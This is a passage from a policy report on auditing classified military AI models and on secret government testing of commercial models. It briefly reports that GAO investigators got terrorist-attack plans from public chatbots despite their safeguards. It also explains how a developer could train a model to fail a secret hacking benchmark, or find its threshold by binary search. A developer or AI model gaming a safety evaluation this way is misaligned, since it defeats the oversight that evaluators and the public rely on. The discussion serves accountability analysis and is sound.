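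An earlier audit of Maven's contracts also found gaps in the paperwork. MeriTalk's *DoD IG* reports that officials had monitored the contractors successfully but had not documented their metrics and procedures. Auditors can't examine an AI tool that is missing from the inventory, or compare a tool's performance over time if nobody recorded how the programme measured it. In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began following up on the recommendations from five evaluations, including the one on Maven.

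### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its October 2026 report on military AI covered ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. GAO surveyed one official on each project, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the system's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

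GAO found that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April.

The survey shows what officials knew about their projects, but not how often the systems made mistakes. GAO can test models when it has access to them. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that in November GAO investigators got detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the chatbots' safeguards. Anyone can use versions of those four products.

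ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) tells intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO's cleared staff, but generally not to provide information for audits of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities", which include collection operations and analytical techniques. An intelligence agency could plausibly call the launcher detector an analytical technique. The agency would still have to consider GAO's request individually, look for another way to help and justify any refusal in writing. If the army ran the detector without national intelligence funds, the Pentagon's own rules on access would apply.

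The directive followed complaints from GAO. In testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee, McClanahan quotes GAO complaining around 2010 that the agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded GAO's work" for the intelligence committees. Secrecy can also affect what GAO counts and publishes. GAO (2022) is the public version of a more sensitive report and omits material at the Pentagon's request. In it, GAO noted that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI projects excluded classified activities.

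### Congress and the courts

The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the core activities that GAO generally can't audit. By law, the agencies must keep them informed, and members of Congress don't need a security clearance. The committees can question officials, demand documents and cut a programme's budget. But they have small staffs and no laboratory for testing models, so they depend on what agencies and auditors report. The 2022 evaluation of the NSA found that the Pentagon's AI centre could improve the AI reports Congress had required from it.

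Committees can also get others to investigate. GAO's October review began with a Senate report on the 2025 defence bill, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

Courts examine a model only when someone brings a case. Judges can read secret evidence in private, but the government can ask them to exclude it under the state secrets privilege, which sometimes ends the case. The Anthropic litigation produced one of the fullest public descriptions of how the Pentagon tests and updates a model. That was possible because Anthropic built Claude Gov and had its own evidence. If the launcher detector mistook a villager's lorry for a launcher, the villager would have no such evidence and might never learn that a model was involved.

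### Outside experts, journalists and the public

An agency can give security clearances to university researchers or contractors and hire them to test a model. These outsiders may have more engineering skill than any official watchdog. But their access depends on a contract, so the agency can decide what they test and keep the results secret. No public account seems to describe outside experts auditing a model trained on state secrets.

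Journalists and campaigners can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold properly classified ones. In March 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union requested records on the NSA's use of AI (ACLU, 2024). Its request cited Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and noted that the Pentagon had started the evaluation alone in 2020, dropped it, and announced it again a year later as a joint one, for reasons that remained unclear. The evaluation's web page labels the report classified but links to a copy in a freedom of information reading room, presumably with the secrets removed.

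The press can also find people who use a system, as it did with Maven and Claude. These sources can describe a model's failures, but reporters can't measure how common the failures are.

### British watchdogs

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material from the British intelligence agencies, but ministers can withhold some of it and the prime minister can remove passages from the committee's reports. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how agencies use surveillance powers and has a panel of technical advisers. The National Audit Office can examine the Ministry of Defence's spending. None appears to have published an audit of a classified model's accuracy. British freedom of information law exempts information from or about the intelligence agencies, but the Ministry of Defence usually has to weigh secrecy against the public interest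 when deciding whether to release information.

### Secret tests of public models

Governments also use secret knowledge to test commercial models. A weapons designer can tell whether a chatbot's answer about a bomb is correct, and a government biologist can do the same for a pathogen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced in May 2026 that it had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do and not just what it refuses.

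Developers don't necessarily get the details of the government's tests. In the nuclear-risk project, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it had written to be shareable. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a different arrangement for hacking. It requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

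*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. A developer might learn that its model is covered but not which ability put it over the threshold, so it wouldn't know what to fix.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Its tasks might include unrepaired software flaws, and a developer that had the tasks could train a model to fail them. If scores ran from 0 to 1,000 and a developer could score its own models accurately, it could find the threshold even from yes-or-no results with about ten well-chosen submissions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

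Civilian testing has also become more secretive. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

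Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes one compromise, in which officials would keep the tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on a model's computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether they are under review.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes an old accountability problem worse. Deeks compares national security decisions to a black box because secrecy hides them from the public. An AI system is a second black box inside the first, since even its creators may not be able to explain its decisions.

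The usual remedies for secrecy and opacity work less well when a model is both secret and opaque. Suppose the launcher detector labels a fuel tanker a launcher. Questioning officials is the usual remedy for secrecy, and a cleared investigator could ask an analyst to explain such a mistake, but the detector gives only a score of 0.91. The usual remedy for opacity is outside testing, but the hundreds of researchers who could look for the cause in a public detector have no access to this one.

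The obvious reply is that cleared oversight bodies can do the job, because they can see what the public can't. The strength of this reply depends on how many auditors there are and how good they are. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

Good access can make up for much of the difference in numbers between a few cleared auditors and many outside researchers, provided the auditors know how to use it. In a hypothetical case, if 200 outside researchers each had a 2 per cent chance of finding a fault, the group would find it 98 per cent of the time. Five cleared auditors with the same individual chance would find it about 10 per cent of the time. But if access to the weights, logs and training records raised each auditor's chance to 20 per cent, they would find it 67 per cent of the time.

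The public record supports the reply from Deeks's critics better on auditors' access than on their skill. The NSA's inspector general got the records it asked for, and inspectors general have found weaknesses in how agencies manage secret AI. But their public summaries don't show that anyone independently measured a model's errors. GAO has tested chatbots itself, but it can't count on access to intelligence models. The critics could fairly answer that the classified reports may contain the missing measurements, but voters can't check, which is part of Deeks's complaint.

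Her argument also applies more to some models than to others. An auditor can measure the launcher detector's hit rate without understanding its weights, because analysts have already marked the launchers in the test images. A language model that ranks targets or writes briefs for commanders is harder to audit, since experts may disagree about the right answer. The auditor then has more need to see the model's reasons, which the inner box hides.

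### What outsiders could verify

Unclassified summaries are the most common remedy. An outsider can confirm from the Maven summary that an audit took place, what it set out to assess and what the agency still had to fix. Later reports can show whether the agency fixed those problems. A summary would be more useful if it also stated whether the auditors had run the model themselves, and an enemy would learn almost nothing from that.

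Developers often publish a document describing a model's purpose, training data, tests and known limits. An agency could write a classified version for auditors and a shorter one for the public. For the launcher detector, the public version might give the responsible office, the date of the last independent test and the rule that an analyst must confirm every detection. Outsiders could compare the public version with budgets, contracts and later versions, but they would have to trust the agency's assurance that it matched the classified one.

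The agency could publish a hash, or file fingerprint, of the classified version now, so that anyone could check decades later whether the declassified text matched the original. It would need to add a long random number to the text before hashing it, so that nobody could guess the contents and check the guess. It could hash each page separately in case some pages stayed secret.

Publishing the test method while keeping the results secret would let outside experts judge whether a test could find a problem. If the ministry tested the detector on only 25 netted launchers, a statistician could point out the 19-point margin of error without seeing the images. Experts could also notice that a test for memorised data relied only on queries. They still couldn't tell whether the model had passed, and the ministry would have to describe the test conditions vaguely enough to hide which kinds of camouflage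 worried it.

Independent evaluators with security clearances could check the results. The public would know who they were, who paid them, and whether they had access to the model's weights and could use their own test images. An evaluator's approval would be more credible if the agency couldn't choose the questions or end the contract over an unwelcome answer. Evaluators would also need the right to say publicly that they disagreed with the agency, even if the reasons had to stay secret.
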